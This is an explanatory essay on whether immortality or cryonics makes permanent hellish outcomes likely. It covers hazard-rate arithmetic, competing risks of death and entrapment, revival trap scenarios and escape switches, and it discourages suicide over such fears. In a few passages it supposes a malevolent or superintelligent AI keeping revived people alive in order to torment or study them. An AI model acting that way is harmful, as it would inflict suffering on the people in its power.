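# Does living for a very long time make hellish outcomes likely, and can anything stay safe over astronomical time?

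## The argument from endless time and the arithmetic behind it

A person who never aged would still face accidents, violence and bad luck every year. Most people can ignore the remotest of these dangers over eighty years, but they become harder to ignore over a million or a billion, and over endless time it can seem that anything with some chance of happening must eventually happen. A few of the possibilities look worse than death, such as endless captivity or a mind stuck in agony. People have long worried about immortality for this reason, and the worry raises two questions. Does a very long life make a hellish outcome likely? And can anything (a person, a civilisation, a set of values) stay safe over astronomical time, meaning spans from millions of years to ages far longer than the present age of the universe?

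In 2011, a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the future of technology, raised this worry despite being firmly in favour of immortality. The commenter argued that an immortal has some tiny chance at any given moment of falling into inescapable torment, as in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", where a computer keeps its last human victims alive in order to torture them. Because an unlikely result must occur at least once in an infinite number of trials, the commenter reasoned, the immortal would eventually be trapped. Much of the thread was a dispute over whether an immortal should keep an off switch, but one person replied that an unlikely event need never happen if its chance at each moment shrinks quickly enough over time.

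People on the same forum had already had this argument about death. In 2008 Mitchell Porter wrote that anyone's chance of living forever must be infinitesimal, because every stretch of time carries some chance of death, and the chance of surviving them all is the product of infinitely many numbers below 1. Someone replied that this is a mathematical mistake. Suppose a person has a 1/2 chance of living another fifty years, then a 3/4 chance of surviving the next fifty, then 7/8, and so on. These infinitely many numbers are all below 1, but their product is about 0.29, so the person has about a 29% chance of never dying.

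Porter was writing about death and the 2011 commenter about something worse, but the same arithmetic applies to both. The *hazard rate* of an event is the chance that it happens in a given year, provided it has not happened before. The *cumulative risk* is the chance that it happens at least once over a period of years. A *hellish outcome* is a state so bad for those in it that not existing would be better for them. It is temporary if they eventually get out, as a year of torture may be. A *permanent state* is one that nobody who enters ever leaves, which probability theorists call "absorbing". Death, on the usual view, is permanent but not hellish. The 2011 argument concerns a state that is both permanent and hellish.

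### When endless risks add up to certainty

Write p(t) for the hazard rate in year t, and suppose it is always below 1, since a hazard of 1 would settle the matter in a single year. The chance of getting through the first year is 1 − p(1). The chance of getting through the second year as well is that number times 1 − p(2). The chance that the event never happens is therefore the endless product

(1 − p(1)) × (1 − p(2)) × (1 − p(3)) × …

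The calculation doesn't require the years to be independent, because a hazard rate is already the risk for someone who has come through everything so far.

This product is greater than zero exactly when the sum p(1) + p(2) + p(3) + … is finite, so whether Porter or his critic is right depends on that sum. Balázs, in *A product-sum lemma*, states this as a fact of calculus for risks that tend to zero. If the risks do not tend to zero, the sum is infinite and the product is zero. When the sum is finite, the event has a *finite total risk* and a positive chance of never happening.

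Half of the proof shows that if the yearly hazards add up to infinity, the chance of escaping forever is zero. For any number x, 1 − x is at most e^(−x), where e is about 2.718. If x is the hazard in a given year, 1 − x is the chance of surviving that year, so the product of all the yearly survival chances is at most e raised to minus the sum of the hazards. If the hazards add up to 10, the chance of escaping is at most one in 22,000. As the sum grows without limit, this upper bound falls to zero.

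The other half shows that if the yearly hazards have a finite sum, a person has some chance of never meeting the event. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Because the total is finite, there is some year after which the remaining hazards add up to less than one half. Anyone who reaches that year has a better than even chance of never meeting the event. Reaching it takes a finite number of years, and the person has some chance of surviving each one. cvalente (2013), in *proof of convergence criterion for infinite product*, reaches the same result with logarithms. For a small risk p, the logarithm of 1 − p is very nearly −p, so multiplying the survival chances is almost equivalent to adding the risks.

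I think what makes Porter's version tempting is the ratchet in it.

Once the chance of survival falls, it can never rise again, because no later factor in the product can exceed 1. Stathis Papaioannou made this point in a mailing-list argument that Mazer (2005) quoted in *RE*. He imagined a person whose copies double at every step, with a risk to each copy that varies at random, and argued that a long run of bad steps could push the product as close to zero as one likes, and no good run could raise it again. He is right that the losses are permanent, but they may still have a finite total, which would keep the product above zero. If the risk to each copy is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average chance of losing every copy is 1/3 after the first doubling, then 1/5, then 1/9, and so on. All these chances together add up to less than 1, so the person has a positive chance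 of lasting for ever, even allowing for bad runs.

### Three hazards over long spans

The first case is a constant hazard of one in a million a year. Added up over endless time, the hazard is infinite, so the event is certain to happen eventually, and it will almost certainly happen soon by astronomical standards. About 37% of people exposed to it would get through a million years. The share who would get through a billion is e^(−1000), which has 434 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

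Now suppose the hazard in year t is 0.01/t. It starts at 1%, ten thousand times the constant hazard, then falls to one in 100,000 in year 1,000 and one in 100 billion in year one billion. The sum of the yearly hazards is again infinite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so this event too is certain to happen given endless time. But the sum grows very slowly. The share of people still unharmed after N years is close to N^(−0.01), so making the period ten times longer reduces that share by only about 2.3%. About 81% are still unharmed after a billion years, and about 10% after 10^100 years.

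In the series from the 2008 exchange, the risk is 1/2 in the first fifty years, 1/4 in the next fifty, 1/8 in the fifty after that, and so on. These risks add up to 1. Nearly all the danger falls in the first two centuries, and 29% of people escape it permanently.

| Chance of having escaped after | One in a million every year | 0.01/t in year t | Halving every fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 99.9% | 93% | 29% |
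| 1 million years | 37% | 87% | 29% |
| 1 billion years | practically 0 | 81% | 29% |
| 10^100 years | practically 0 | 10% | 29% |
| for ever | 0 | 0 | 29% |

A hazard that is certain to strike eventually is therefore not necessarily likely to strike within astronomical time, or vice versa. Of the hazards in the last two columns, the one that is bound to strike eventually is the safer choice for anyone who doesn't expect to live longer than roughly 10^54 years. The halving series is less likely ever to strike, but much more likely to strike in the first thousand years.

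The 2011 commenter also argued that over a finite span of 10^100 years, a negligible chance would build up into a significant one. Whether it does depends on the annual hazard, which the commenter did not give. A constant hazard of one in 10^100 a year produces a cumulative risk of 63% over that span, while a hazard a thousand times smaller produces 0.1%. Both annual hazards are negligible in the ordinary sense, and intuition doesn't help in telling them apart.

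If a bad state is temporary, the argument from endless time applies to leaving it as well as to entering it, which people who frighten themselves with the argument tend to miss. Suppose a person has a one in a million chance each year of falling into some hellish condition, and once there has a one in a hundred chance each year of leaving. Over endless time the person is certain to fall in, and certain to escape each time. Over a billion years they would go through about a thousand episodes lasting a century each on average, which adds up to some 100,000 years of misery, or one year in ten thousand. That is a dreadful amount of suffering, but far less than in the permanent case, where the share of time spent in the bad state climbs towards 100%. Another participant in the 2011 thread doubted that the permanent case could arise, since physics seems to allow very long captivity but no trap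 with zero chance of escape. But even if the chance of escape never reaches zero, it might shrink so fast that the yearly chances add up to a finite total, and some captives would never get out.

### Whether a hazard can go on falling

Porter's inference fails, but he might still be right about immortality if some part of the hazard never falls below a fixed floor. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) starts from the premise that any finite safeguard leaves some random events beyond its reach. Its example is that, given long enough, a person's head will spontaneously quantum-tunnel away from the body. A floor of any size makes such an event certain over infinite time, and the paper's solution is to keep making copies. A very low floor would matter little for a long time, since a risk of one in 10^103 a year adds up to only about a one in 1,000 chance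 over the first 10^100 years.

Whether the probability has a floor depends partly on whether the system can keep changing or must repeat earlier states. *On immortality*, a LessWrong post by a user called Algon, argued that every arrangement of atoms would recur given infinite time. In a comment, a mathematician with the username ChaosMote gave a counterexample. A particle moves along a line one step at a time, left with probability 1/10 and right with probability 9/10. It has some chance of being back at its starting point at each of the infinitely many even-numbered steps. But because the particle tends to drift right, those chances shrink fast, and the probability that it ever returns is only 20%.

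A system with finitely many states behaves differently. Another commenter in the thread argued that if such a system can eventually get from every state to every other, even its rarest transition has some minimum probability, so over infinite time it returns to every state again and again. This condition rules out permanent states, because the system can never leave one. If there is a single permanent state and a finite system can reach it from every other state, the system is certain to end there. If there are two or more, it ends in whichever it reaches first.

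The phrase "non-zero probability" also blurs the difference between a chance in the world and a chance that expresses ignorance. Suppose someone thinks a certain danger is equally likely to be impossible or to have a constant hazard of one in a million a year. For this person, the probability of disaster is above zero in every future year, but the probability that it never happens is at least one half, because there is a 50% chance that the danger is impossible. After a million years without disaster, the probability that the danger is real drops from 50% to about 27%, and the hazard this person should expect drops with it. So an immortal who cannot rule out eternal torment in any given year has not shown that it is certain, or even likely.

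Suppose, finally, that the hazard keeps falling and has no floor. The total hazard over endless time can still be infinite, as 0.01/t shows. Sandberg and Armstrong consider hazards of the form k/t^α, where k is a constant and α sets how steeply the risk declines. They find that the total is finite if α is greater than 1 and infinite if α equals 1. With k at 0.01, about 98% of people escape for ever if α is 2, about 90% if it is 1.1, and none if it is 1. Yet in year 1,000 the hazards for 1.1 and 1 differ only by a factor of two, at roughly one in 200,000 and one in 100,000. No record of past safety, however long, could establish that the total is finite, because the total depends on all future years. Anyone who claims that it is finite therefore needs a reason to think that whatever has been pushing the hazard down will keep doing so.

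## A person who no longer ages

Suppose medicine ended ageing and its diseases, so that a person could die only from an accident, violence or a disaster. Nautilus explains that actuaries define ageing as a rise in the death rate. A 20-year-old man has about a one in 1,000 chance of dying before his next birthday, and a 40-year-old has about a two in 1,000 chance. If the older man's chance were still one in 1,000, an actuary would say that he had not aged, even if he looked older. A person who no longer ages therefore has a constant yearly risk of death, and the size of that risk determines how long they can expect to live.

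### How long people would live without ageing

If the hazard is p a year, the average time until death is 1/p years. The economist Bryan Caplan gave this rule in a comment on Econlib (2009). He also gave one for the median, the age that half of people reach, which is the x that solves (1 − p)^x = 0.5. A hazard of one in 1,400 gives an average of 1,400 years and a median of about 970. The average is higher because a few people live for a very long time. Anders Sandberg's *Survivorship curves and existential risk* adds that expected remaining life never shrinks under a constant hazard. Someone who had already lived 5,000 years could still expect another 1,400.

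The figure of 1,400 years comes from Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which estimates life expectancy without ageing to weigh the dangers of superintelligent AI against the cures it might bring. Bostrom puts the death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries at 0.05% to 0.08% a year. He got his estimate by dividing 1 by 0.07%. The two ends of his range would give 2,000 and 1,250 years.

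American data roughly support his claim. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) puts a 20-year-old's chance of dying within the year at 0.0714%. A person whose risk stayed at that level would live about 1,400 years on average. But the rate rises to 0.0915% by age 24, and the average over the five years is about 0.083%, which gives 1,200 years. The table includes people who were already ill, which may account for part of the gap.

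An average death rate also leaves out differences in risk between people. In the same table, American women in their early twenties die at about 0.044% a year and men at about 0.12%. If those rates never changed, the women would live about 2,260 years on average and the men about 840. The mean for the two groups together would be about 1,550 years, well above the 1,200 calculated from the combined rate, because that rate would fall over the centuries as the men died off. A reader described this effect in a comment under Sandberg's essay.

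Children are far safer. The risk of death in the American table is lowest at age ten, at 0.0098% a year, and a person who kept that risk would live about 10,200 years on average. Discover's *If You Never Aged, How Long Would You Live?* considered accidents alone. It put an American adult's chance of a fatal accident at one in 1,743 a year, for an average life of 1,743 years, and a nine-year-old's at about one in 10,000. The child's figure looks out of date, since Arias and colleagues put a nine-year-old's risk of death from all causes at about one in 9,600, and accidents can hardly cause nearly all of those deaths. The demographer James Vaupel told the magazine that about 37% of people would outlive the 10,000-year average and reach 20,000 on average. Both numbers follow from a constant risk, under which a share of 1/e, or 37%, reaches the average and can then expect another 10,000 years.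 Scientific American reports a similar range, 1,000 to 20,000 years, from the ageing researcher João Pedro de Magalhães.

None of these lives lasts anywhere near astronomical time. For someone with a life expectancy of 1,400 years, the chance of living a million years is e^(−714), which is effectively zero. An accident would almost certainly kill them long before a one-in-ten-million horror had much chance of happening.

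### When death and hell compete

Death and a permanent hellish state are *competing risks*: whichever strikes first prevents the other. Let d be the yearly risk of death and h the yearly risk of falling into the permanent hellish state, both constant. Call q the chance that hell comes first. Hell may come this year, with probability h. Or neither may come, with probability 1 − h − d, in which case the person starts next year facing the same chance q as before. So q = h + (1 − h − d)q, which gives

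q = h / (h + d)

Nobody has data on h. For earthly torments it is zero now, because ageing ends every captivity within decades. Suppose, for illustration, that it is one in ten million a year. A 20-year-old American today, with about 60 years left, would have a 0.0006% chance of a hellish outcome before death. If that person stopped ageing and kept a death rate of one in 1,400 a year, the chance would be 0.014%. The table shows how this chance changes as the death rate falls further.

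| Yearly risk of death (d) | Chance that hell comes first | Average years before either |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 9% | 909,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 99% | 9.9 million |
| none | 100% | 10 million |

This is the strongest form of the argument from endless time. It contains no mistake about infinite products and doesn't need infinite time, since in the one-in-a-billion case the wait averages about ten million years. The people in the lower rows are no more reckless than the others, since h is the same for everyone. They are more likely to end up in hell because they no longer die first. Removing death without lowering h therefore makes hell likely.

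This result fits Nagasawa's hypothesis in *Pro-Immortalism and Pro-Mortalism* that the best possible immortality is better than the best possible mortal life, but the worst possible immortality is worse than the worst possible mortal life. He suggests this is why no general argument has shown that either immortality or mortality is better. If he is right, a person deciding whether to become immortal needs to know the odds of each kind of immortality, which depend on h.

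The result also depends on the hellish state being permanent, which is a strong assumption. A captive who had only stopped ageing could still die from accidents or violence, and at a 20-year-old's death rate the torment would last about 1,400 years on average. Bhattacharya and Simpson (2014), in *Life in Over-abundance*, follow the philosopher Mark Walker in expecting any foreseeable life extension to need repeated treatment. If so, a captive would begin to age again unless the captor kept up the treatment. For hell to be permanent, whatever protects the person from death must keep working throughout their captivity, even if they want to die.

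### Whether care lowers both risks

The table keeps h fixed while d falls a millionfold. In practice, some of what protects people from death would also protect them from capture. Suppose both risks fall by a factor of 1,000, so that d goes from one in 1,000 to one in a million and h from one in ten million to one in ten billion. Life expectancy rises from a thousand years to a million, but the chance of hell stays at 0.01% because it depends only on the ratio of h to d. If h falls only tenfold, the chance rises to about 1%, and if h does not fall at all, it rises to 9%.

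The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks people who no longer age would be far too careful. In *Humanity's End* (2010), which Bhattacharya and Simpson set out to rebut, he predicts that people with centuries to lose will retreat from the world. If they drove to the cinema, they would see the same film as anyone else, but they would lose far more in a crash. Agar says the film would have to be over a hundred times better for the trip to be as easy a decision as it is now.

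Bhattacharya and Simpson reply that people don't weigh remote risks in this way. If they did, young people would be more cautious than old people because they have more years to lose, but surveys find the opposite. Bhattacharya and Simpson add that Agar's calculation works only if a trip to the cinema is barely worth the risk today, whereas for most people it is worth the risk many times over.

Their reply is convincing for lives of about a thousand years and much less so for longer ones. In a personal essay, Warner puts the risk of death on a ten-mile drive at one in 8.3 million. For a person with 61 years left, that amounts to about four minutes of expected life, and for a person with 980 years left, about an hour. Many people would give up an hour for an evening out. But for a person with a million years left, the same drive takes away 44 days. A life expectancy of a million years requires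 a total risk of death of about one in a million a year. About eight such drives would use up that year's allowance, so a person would need either extreme caution or a much safer world.

Staying at home protects a person from car crashes but does little against a captor or a cruel government. Agar's recluses would therefore have a much lower d but nearly the same h, the combination that makes hell likely. Someone who fears hell more than death has reason to be wary of precautions that work only against death. Less violence, or laws that reliably protect people from one another, would lower both d and h.

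Proportional care is not enough for someone who intends never to die, because h has to fall fast enough for its total over all time to stay finite. A risk of one in ten million a year is one in 100,000 per century. If that risk halves every century, the total over all time is 1/100,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …), or two in 100,000. A person who could not die would then have a 0.002% chance of ever entering the hellish state, compared with 100% if h stayed constant. Seven-eighths of the risk would fall in the first three centuries.

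Delay increases the total risk. If the risk stays at one in 100,000 per century for ten centuries before the halving begins, the total is twelve in 100,000, six times what it would be if the halving began immediately. Sandberg likewise concludes that, for dangers to humanity as a whole, an early cut in the hazard improves the long-run outlook more than an equal cut made later.

The chance of hell is higher if the halving stops early. If it stops after a thousand years, h stays at about one in ten billion a year, which would add about a 9% chance of hell over the next billion years and 62% over ten billion.

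Hazards have fallen this fast before, at least for a while. By Warner's figures, deaths per mile on American roads fell about fifteenfold between the 1920s and 2024, or nearly four halvings in a century. But these deaths are accidents, which engineers can study and nobody is trying to cause, whereas a captor may adapt to whatever precautions people take.

### A long good life with rare agony

If people can recover from a hellish state, a person can be practically certain to suffer and yet spend only about one year in 10,000 suffering, as in the earlier example of century-long episodes. The share is the same for someone who has a one in 10,000 chance each year of falling into agony and recovers after a year on average. Over a million years, that person would go through about a hundred episodes.

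A longer life raises the chance of ever being in agony but not the expected share of life spent in it. With a life expectancy of 1,400 years, the person has about a 12% chance of at least one episode of agony. With a life expectancy of a million years, the chance is 99%. In both cases they can expect to spend about 0.01% of their life in agony.

On views that add up good and bad, the life's value depends on that share. Bostrom's model multiplies each year by a weight for its quality and sums the results. His weights are all positive, but the same method works with negative weights for years that are worse than not existing. This person has about 10,000 good years for each year of agony, so the life is good overall unless a year of agony is more than 10,000 times as bad as a good year is good. If it is a hundred times as bad, the agony cancels out 1% of the good.

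This assumes that the good years stay good. If dread of the next episode spoiled them, the total would be much lower. Agar makes a similar claim about the fear of death. Bhattacharya and Simpson's evidence counts against him here too, since most people ignore remote dangers and many cannot tell whether a risk of one in 100,000 is large or small. But their evidence comes from people who have not yet experienced the danger, and someone who had been through forty episodes might find the next one harder to ignore.

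Suppose the trap lasts T years instead of for ever, and the person dies when it ends. The expected number of good years is 1/(h + d), and the expected number of years in the trap is T × h/(h + d). The ratio of trap years to good years is therefore hT, which does not depend on d. With h at one in ten million, lowering d from one in 1,000 to one in a billion makes both the chance of hell and the expected number of good years before it about 9,900 times larger. If we judge a life by adding up the good and the bad in it, there is therefore no objection to making death rarer, provided that hT is small enough. At this value of h, if a year of agony is a thousand times as bad as a good year is good, the life is worth living if the trap lasts less than 10,000 years.

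If the trap lasts for ever, any h above zero gives an infinite expected loss, so a one in ten million chance of endless torment comes out no worse than a one in a trillion chance. One way to avoid this result is to discount the future. Bostrom considers people who care less about later events, in one example by 3% a year. At that rate, a torment that begins in a thousand years counts for less than a trillionth of the same torment today. Discounting seems too easy a solution, because the person in the trap will still feel all of the torment.

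Some people give extreme suffering priority over ordinary goods. If they only give it a very large weight, they can still add up the good and bad years. If a year of agony is a million times as bad as a good year is good, the million-year life with a hundred episodes is terrible. On a stricter view, no number of good years can make up for a year of agony. The million-year life is then bad because an episode is practically certain, even though agony takes up only 0.01% of the time.

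The strict view is also hard to defend for short lives. At the same yearly risk, a person who lives for 80 years has about a 0.8% chance of an episode. If nothing could compensate for an episode, even an enjoyable extra year of ordinary life would not be worth the risk. Those who hold the strict view must either accept this or explain why a small chance of agony matters less than certain agony. If they choose to explain, they must also say how large the chance can get before a longer life stops being worth it.

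In an online exchange about such views, one participant described a life that is wonderful except for a tenth of a second of torture every 10,000 years. Few people would probably refuse such a life. The other participant replied that the example assumes that long torture is just many brief tortures added together, and that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its moments. This reply is partly convincing, because a tenth of a second may be too short for much of what makes torture terrible, such as despair or the feeling that it will never end. A person can consistently accept a tenth of a second of torture and refuse a year of it, but they then have to say roughly how long torture must last before good years can no longer make up for it.

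The same disagreement arises over lives with equal amounts of agony. A person who suffers for one year in every 10,000 and a person who suffers for an unbroken century in every million years both spend about 0.01% of their time in agony. On a simple additive view, their lives rank equally. Anyone who thinks a century of continuous agony could destroy a person in a way a single year would not has a reason to prefer the first life, even though its first episode will probably come much sooner.

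## A revived patient who cannot leave

People who want to live far longer than medicine now allows can sign up for cryonics, in which an organisation preserves their body or brain at very low temperature after death in the hope that someone will one day be able to revive them. Cryonics organisations have preserved hundreds of people, and thousands more intend to follow. Nobody knows how to revive any of them. Still, about 28% of more than 330 American physicians found some form of revival at least somewhat plausible, according to the Cryonics Society's *28% of U.S. Physicians Say Brain Revival Possible*, an advocacy group's account of a survey published in May 2026. If patients are revived, other people will have chosen when and how to revive them, and the kind of world they wake into.

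### A bet with nothing to lose

Robert Ettinger, the physics instructor who first seriously proposed cryonics, argued in 1964 that "the freezer is more attractive than the grave". He reasoned that the frozen will get a new life if people learn to revive them, and will otherwise stay dead, as they would have anyway. Game theorists say such an option weakly dominates the alternative, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better. *Cryonics survival and the irreversibility of death* (2024), an article on the American Philosophical Association's blog, reports that supporters still point out that nobody can rule revival out, and that burial and cremation offer no chance of it.

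In *Cryonics*, the philosopher Daniel Story (2024) grants for the sake of argument that revival may work and that its price (80,000 dollars or more, usually paid through life insurance) doesn't matter. But he argues that a revived patient could end up worse off than if they had stayed dead. The patient might wake in what he calls a *trap situation*, in which their life has permanently ceased to be worth living and they cannot end it. Story thinks that people with late-stage Alzheimer's disease and untreatable depression are often already in one.

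A trap situation lasts for the rest of a person's life. An Alzheimer's patient is trapped only until the disease kills them, but a revived patient could be trapped for as long as somebody kept them alive.

Story gives two examples that he considers real possibilities. In one, future humans or superintelligent AIs revive a patient and study them in agonising ways, because someone from our time is a rare source of knowledge about the past. In the other, a technology company runs the patient's mind in a virtual world at 10,000 times normal speed. The patient finds life there unbearably tedious, but the company earns money from the residents and doesn't let them end their lives. It keeps the world running for 50 years, which the patient experiences as 500,000. Story's earlier *Cryonics* (2022), an essay for general readers, has a milder version in which the mind runs at 1,000 times normal speed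 and the patient is miserable for 50,000 years. It also describes a patient who has severe dementia because of the freezing process, and one who cannot adapt to a society that forbids suicide.

The uploaded patient's trap is also temporary, since it ends when the company switches off the world, but outside help would be very slow to arrive from the patient's perspective. If a court took two years to order the patient's release, the patient would experience a wait of 20,000 years.

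In 2022 Story wrote that he didn't know how likely any of this is and that it was unclear how anyone could find out. In 2024 he argued that he didn't need a probability, because a single live possibility of a very bad trap is enough to show that the bet carries some risk. He leaves out possibilities with no evidence behind them, such as simulators who punish cryonics users with billions of years of agony. He also leaves out a botched revival that causes a few minutes of pain before death, since for practical purposes that is no worse than never waking.

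This defeats Ettinger's argument as he stated it, but it leaves open whether cryonics is a good bet. Almost everything people do carries some risk of disaster, and Story accepts that cryonics might be worth the risk. He only asks its supporters to show that traps are unlikely.

Whether revival is a good bet depends on how likely a good revival is compared with a trap. The chance that revival works at all makes no difference, because it scales the expected benefit and harm equally. Suppose a good revival brings 10,000 good years and a trap brings 500,000 bad ones. If a bad year is as bad as a good year is good, the bet is favourable only if a good revival is more than 50 times as likely as a trap. If a bad year is a hundred times as bad, a good revival has to be more than 5,000 times as likely. Ettinger wrote that even slender odds would be worth taking. That may be right about the odds of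 waking, but the odds that a patient who wakes has a good life would have to be very high.

A commenter in *Why am I not signed up for cryonics?*, a LessWrong discussion, thought cryonics might be reasonable for someone who was more bothered by death, and less bothered by outcomes worse than death, than the commenter was. The commenter thought it might also be reasonable for someone with strong reasons to expect that good futures would revive more people than bad futures would.

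### Whether revivers would be kind

One reason to expect that revived patients will be treated well is moral progress. The argument is that a society advanced enough to revive the dead would probably be too decent to torment them. In *You Only Live Twice*, Eliezer Yudkowsky observes that people now think a medieval peasant should have had more dignity than the peasant would have thought to ask for. If standards keep rising like this, patients may be treated better than they expect.

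Story replies that this may be true but nobody can know it. He adds that even kind rulers of a virtual world could trap a revived patient by forbidding suicide, if their reasons are sound for almost every resident but not for that patient. Tena Thau, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Cryonics for all?* (2020) that governments have reason to promote cryonics for everyone, but she names suffering at the hands of revivers as the most serious objection to her proposal.

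Rising moral standards could even put revived patients at risk. In *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation?*, another LessWrong discussion, a participant noted that some people today might want to see a slaveholder suffer if one were still alive. Later generations might feel the same about people who ate meat. Moral progress protects patients only if it includes mercy towards people who fall short of the new standards.

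A 2017 LessWrong post, written to reassure people considering cryonics, argued instead on economic grounds that nobody would revive the dead as slaves, because a society able to repair a frozen brain could create new workers more cheaply. It added that a malevolent AI would not need frozen patients either, since it could create victims to suit its purposes.

This is a good argument against forced labour, but it does not cover Story's research subject, who is valuable because nobody can make a new person from the past, or people who want to punish particular individuals. It is also much weaker once somebody has scanned a brain, because running the scan again would cost little and the people running it would not need to wish the patient any harm. A participant in the brain-preservation discussion imagined preserved minds as free downloads that children would run while learning to program and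 companies would use for dull work.

The 2017 author also argued that people already accept this kind of risk. A brain injury or a coma could leave anyone unable to respond if a cruel regime took over, yet hardly anyone thinks this makes ordinary life a bad bet. So people who accept this small risk now may have no reason to refuse a similar one after revival. But the two risks may not be similar, because, as a commenter pointed out, a patient who wakes long after death is exposed to a much longer stretch of history, in which a bad society has more time to arise. If revival came with a very long life, the patient would also face all the dangers of that life. The comparison with ordinary life shows that people need not refuse every risk of being trapped, but not that this risk is small enough to accept.

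### A guaranteed way out

Ettinger's answer to people who feared the future was that anyone who disliked what they found on waking could choose to die or go back into the freezer. In a trap situation, by definition, they can do neither. An obvious safeguard is to build a way out, in advance, into any mind that might live for a very long time. As long as the way out worked, no hellish state would be permanent.

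The LessWrong commenter who raised the worry about inescapable torment in 2011 wanted immortality with an off switch. Another commenter replied that the switch could be triggered by accident or during a depression that would have passed. If that happened once in a billion minutes, the owner would die after about 1,900 years on average.

Whether 1,900 years is a long time depends on the other dangers. For someone who doesn't age but keeps a 20-year-old's risk of death, the switch would cut life expectancy from 1,400 years to about 800. Without the switch, the person from the earlier calculation whose yearly risk of death is one in a million has about a 9% chance of ending up in a permanent trap and can expect some 909,000 years before death or the trap. With it, they can expect only 1,900, so they would give up more than 99% of their good years to avoid a 9% risk of the trap. To shorten those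 years by less than a tenth, the switch could misfire no more than about once in five trillion minutes.

The original commenter suggested a delay. If the switch took 2,000 years to work and could be cancelled at any time, a slip of the hand or a passing mood would do no harm. Few people would go on wanting to die for 2,000 years unless something was terribly wrong. But a person in a real trap would have to suffer for 2,000 years before getting out. If people fall into traps at a rate of one in ten million a year, that comes to about one bad year for every 5,000 good ones. A much shorter delay would still catch most accidents, though it might not outlast a long depression. For Story's uploaded patient, it would also matter whether the delay was measured in outside time or the patient's own time, since 2,000 years outside would be 20 million years for the patient.

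The other participant was still not persuaded. A delay can make misfires very rare but cannot rule them out, and traps are very rare too, so the participant asked why anyone should build a device that guards against one remote danger by creating another. The commenter answered that a misfire ends a life that would have been good, while a trap produces misery for as long as it lasts. That is a reason to accept more than one misfire for each trap avoided, but working out how many requires an estimate of how often traps occur, and nobody in the thread had one.

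Another participant asked why the switch should end life when it could turn off pain instead. Turning off pain has a large advantage, because a person who chose it by mistake could undo it. The participant said that even with nothing but suffering ahead, they would rather spend the rest of time "building castles in my head", checking now and then whether the suffering had stopped. They also worried that severe pain changes what people value, so people might not stand by a decision they made in agony. They imagined a mind that could always withdraw from its senses into a calm state, and could choose to die only in that state.

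Each kind of switch addresses a different half of Story's definition. An off switch gives back the ability to end one's life, while a pain switch is meant to keep life worth living. The pain switch would therefore have to do more than block pain, since Story's uploaded patient suffers from tedium and a captive might suffer from grief or loneliness. Other participants pointed out that people care about things besides how they feel, and that a pain switch would do little for someone whose survival would destroy everything they valued. But this problem is much rarer than agony. If future engineers could build only one switch, the pain switch looks like the better choice.

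Neither switch helps much against a deliberately cruel captor who can remove it, which is when the patient needs it most. The same participant conceded that anyone able to make a mind suffer without limit could probably also edit the switch out of that mind. The safeguard works best when nobody means harm, as in a failed revival or a future to which the patient cannot adapt.

Suppose a pain switch works in nine traps out of ten and a captor has disabled it in the tenth. If a person falls into one trap every ten million years on average, the switch cuts the chance of being trapped without relief during a given million years from about 10% to 1%. That makes it well worth having, but a person who never died would still be certain to fall into such a trap eventually, because the yearly risk, though ten times smaller, stays constant. To avoid that certainty, the switch would have to become steadily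 harder to disable, or traps steadily rarer.

Some supporters of cryonics want a safeguard that works before the patient wakes. *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation?* begins with a proposal that patients leave instructions to end their preservation if a terrible future seems imminent. Participants objected that a disaster might come too fast for anyone to act, that a new law might forbid the organisation to comply, and that after thousands of years people might be unable to read the instructions. One also doubted that people could give informed consent to such an instruction when they have only a vague idea of the future. Another suggested that patients instead specify when they want to wake. If conditions are bad, the organisation should wait, since a patient who is still frozen may yet have a good future. This instruction is better, but it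 also needs an organisation that stays honest and in control throughout the wait.

Law might protect patients after revival. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how society should prepare for rapid progress in AI, suggests that digital people might have a right to leave certain conditions permanently. Since anyone with a saved copy could bring such a person back, the right would have to include a ban on reloading copies that had objected to it. The paper also considers a design standard requiring any sentient digital mind to be able to express a wish to leave, though this would be useless if nobody were there to listen. Both protections depend on people to enforce them, and the captor must have no power over those people.

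### Why this is no reason to die early

The fact that a long life might end in a trap does not mean it would be safer to die before one can occur, though some people conclude this from arguments like these. One person who had spent more than a month in distress over the possibility of endless torture by an AI argued online that even a one in a billion chance of it would justify dying early. The people who replied gave good reasons to reject this conclusion.

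The one-in-a-billion figure was not an estimate. One respondent said that nobody knows enough about this danger to put even a rough number on it, so the ordinary reasons for staying alive take precedence. The person would certainly lose the rest of their life and the happiness of the people who love them, in order to avoid something that may have no chance of happening to them.

By this reasoning, a bad enough imagined torment also outweighs everything else at any probability above zero. Someone can then invent an equally groundless scenario in which dying leads to the torment, and the same arithmetic leads to the opposite conclusion. Because this method can support any choice, it can't guide action. Story's own rule is to ignore possibilities that no evidence supports.

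Story's objection doesn't support the inference either. He compares two possible outcomes for a person who has already died, and doesn't argue against living. The calculations that give a high chance of hell to people who no longer age assume a made-up risk and imaginary people who almost never die. Everyone alive today ages, so nobody could hold them for ever, and they don't have to settle any question about immortality now. They can respond if evidence of a real danger appears, and in the meantime they can help to make bad futures less likely.

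*Cryonics in the Courtroom* quotes Ettinger and Henderson, who asked in 1967 what parent would hesitate to save a child's life because the child might later be unhappy. This is a good answer for people who are alive now, but it is a weak defence of cryonics, because the parent knows roughly what world the child will live in and will be there to help.

Several respondents also thought that anxiety was driving the argument. Fear makes a remote possibility feel immediate, and it draws attention to the worst futures and away from the good ones, which they considered much more likely. They suggested taking time away from the subject and talking with other people, and one offered to talk by phone. The person wrote back that the replies had helped. Anyone considering suicide because of these thoughts should talk to someone now, such as a friend, a doctor or a crisis line, without waiting to find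 the flaw in the argument.

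## A mind kept alive by backup copies

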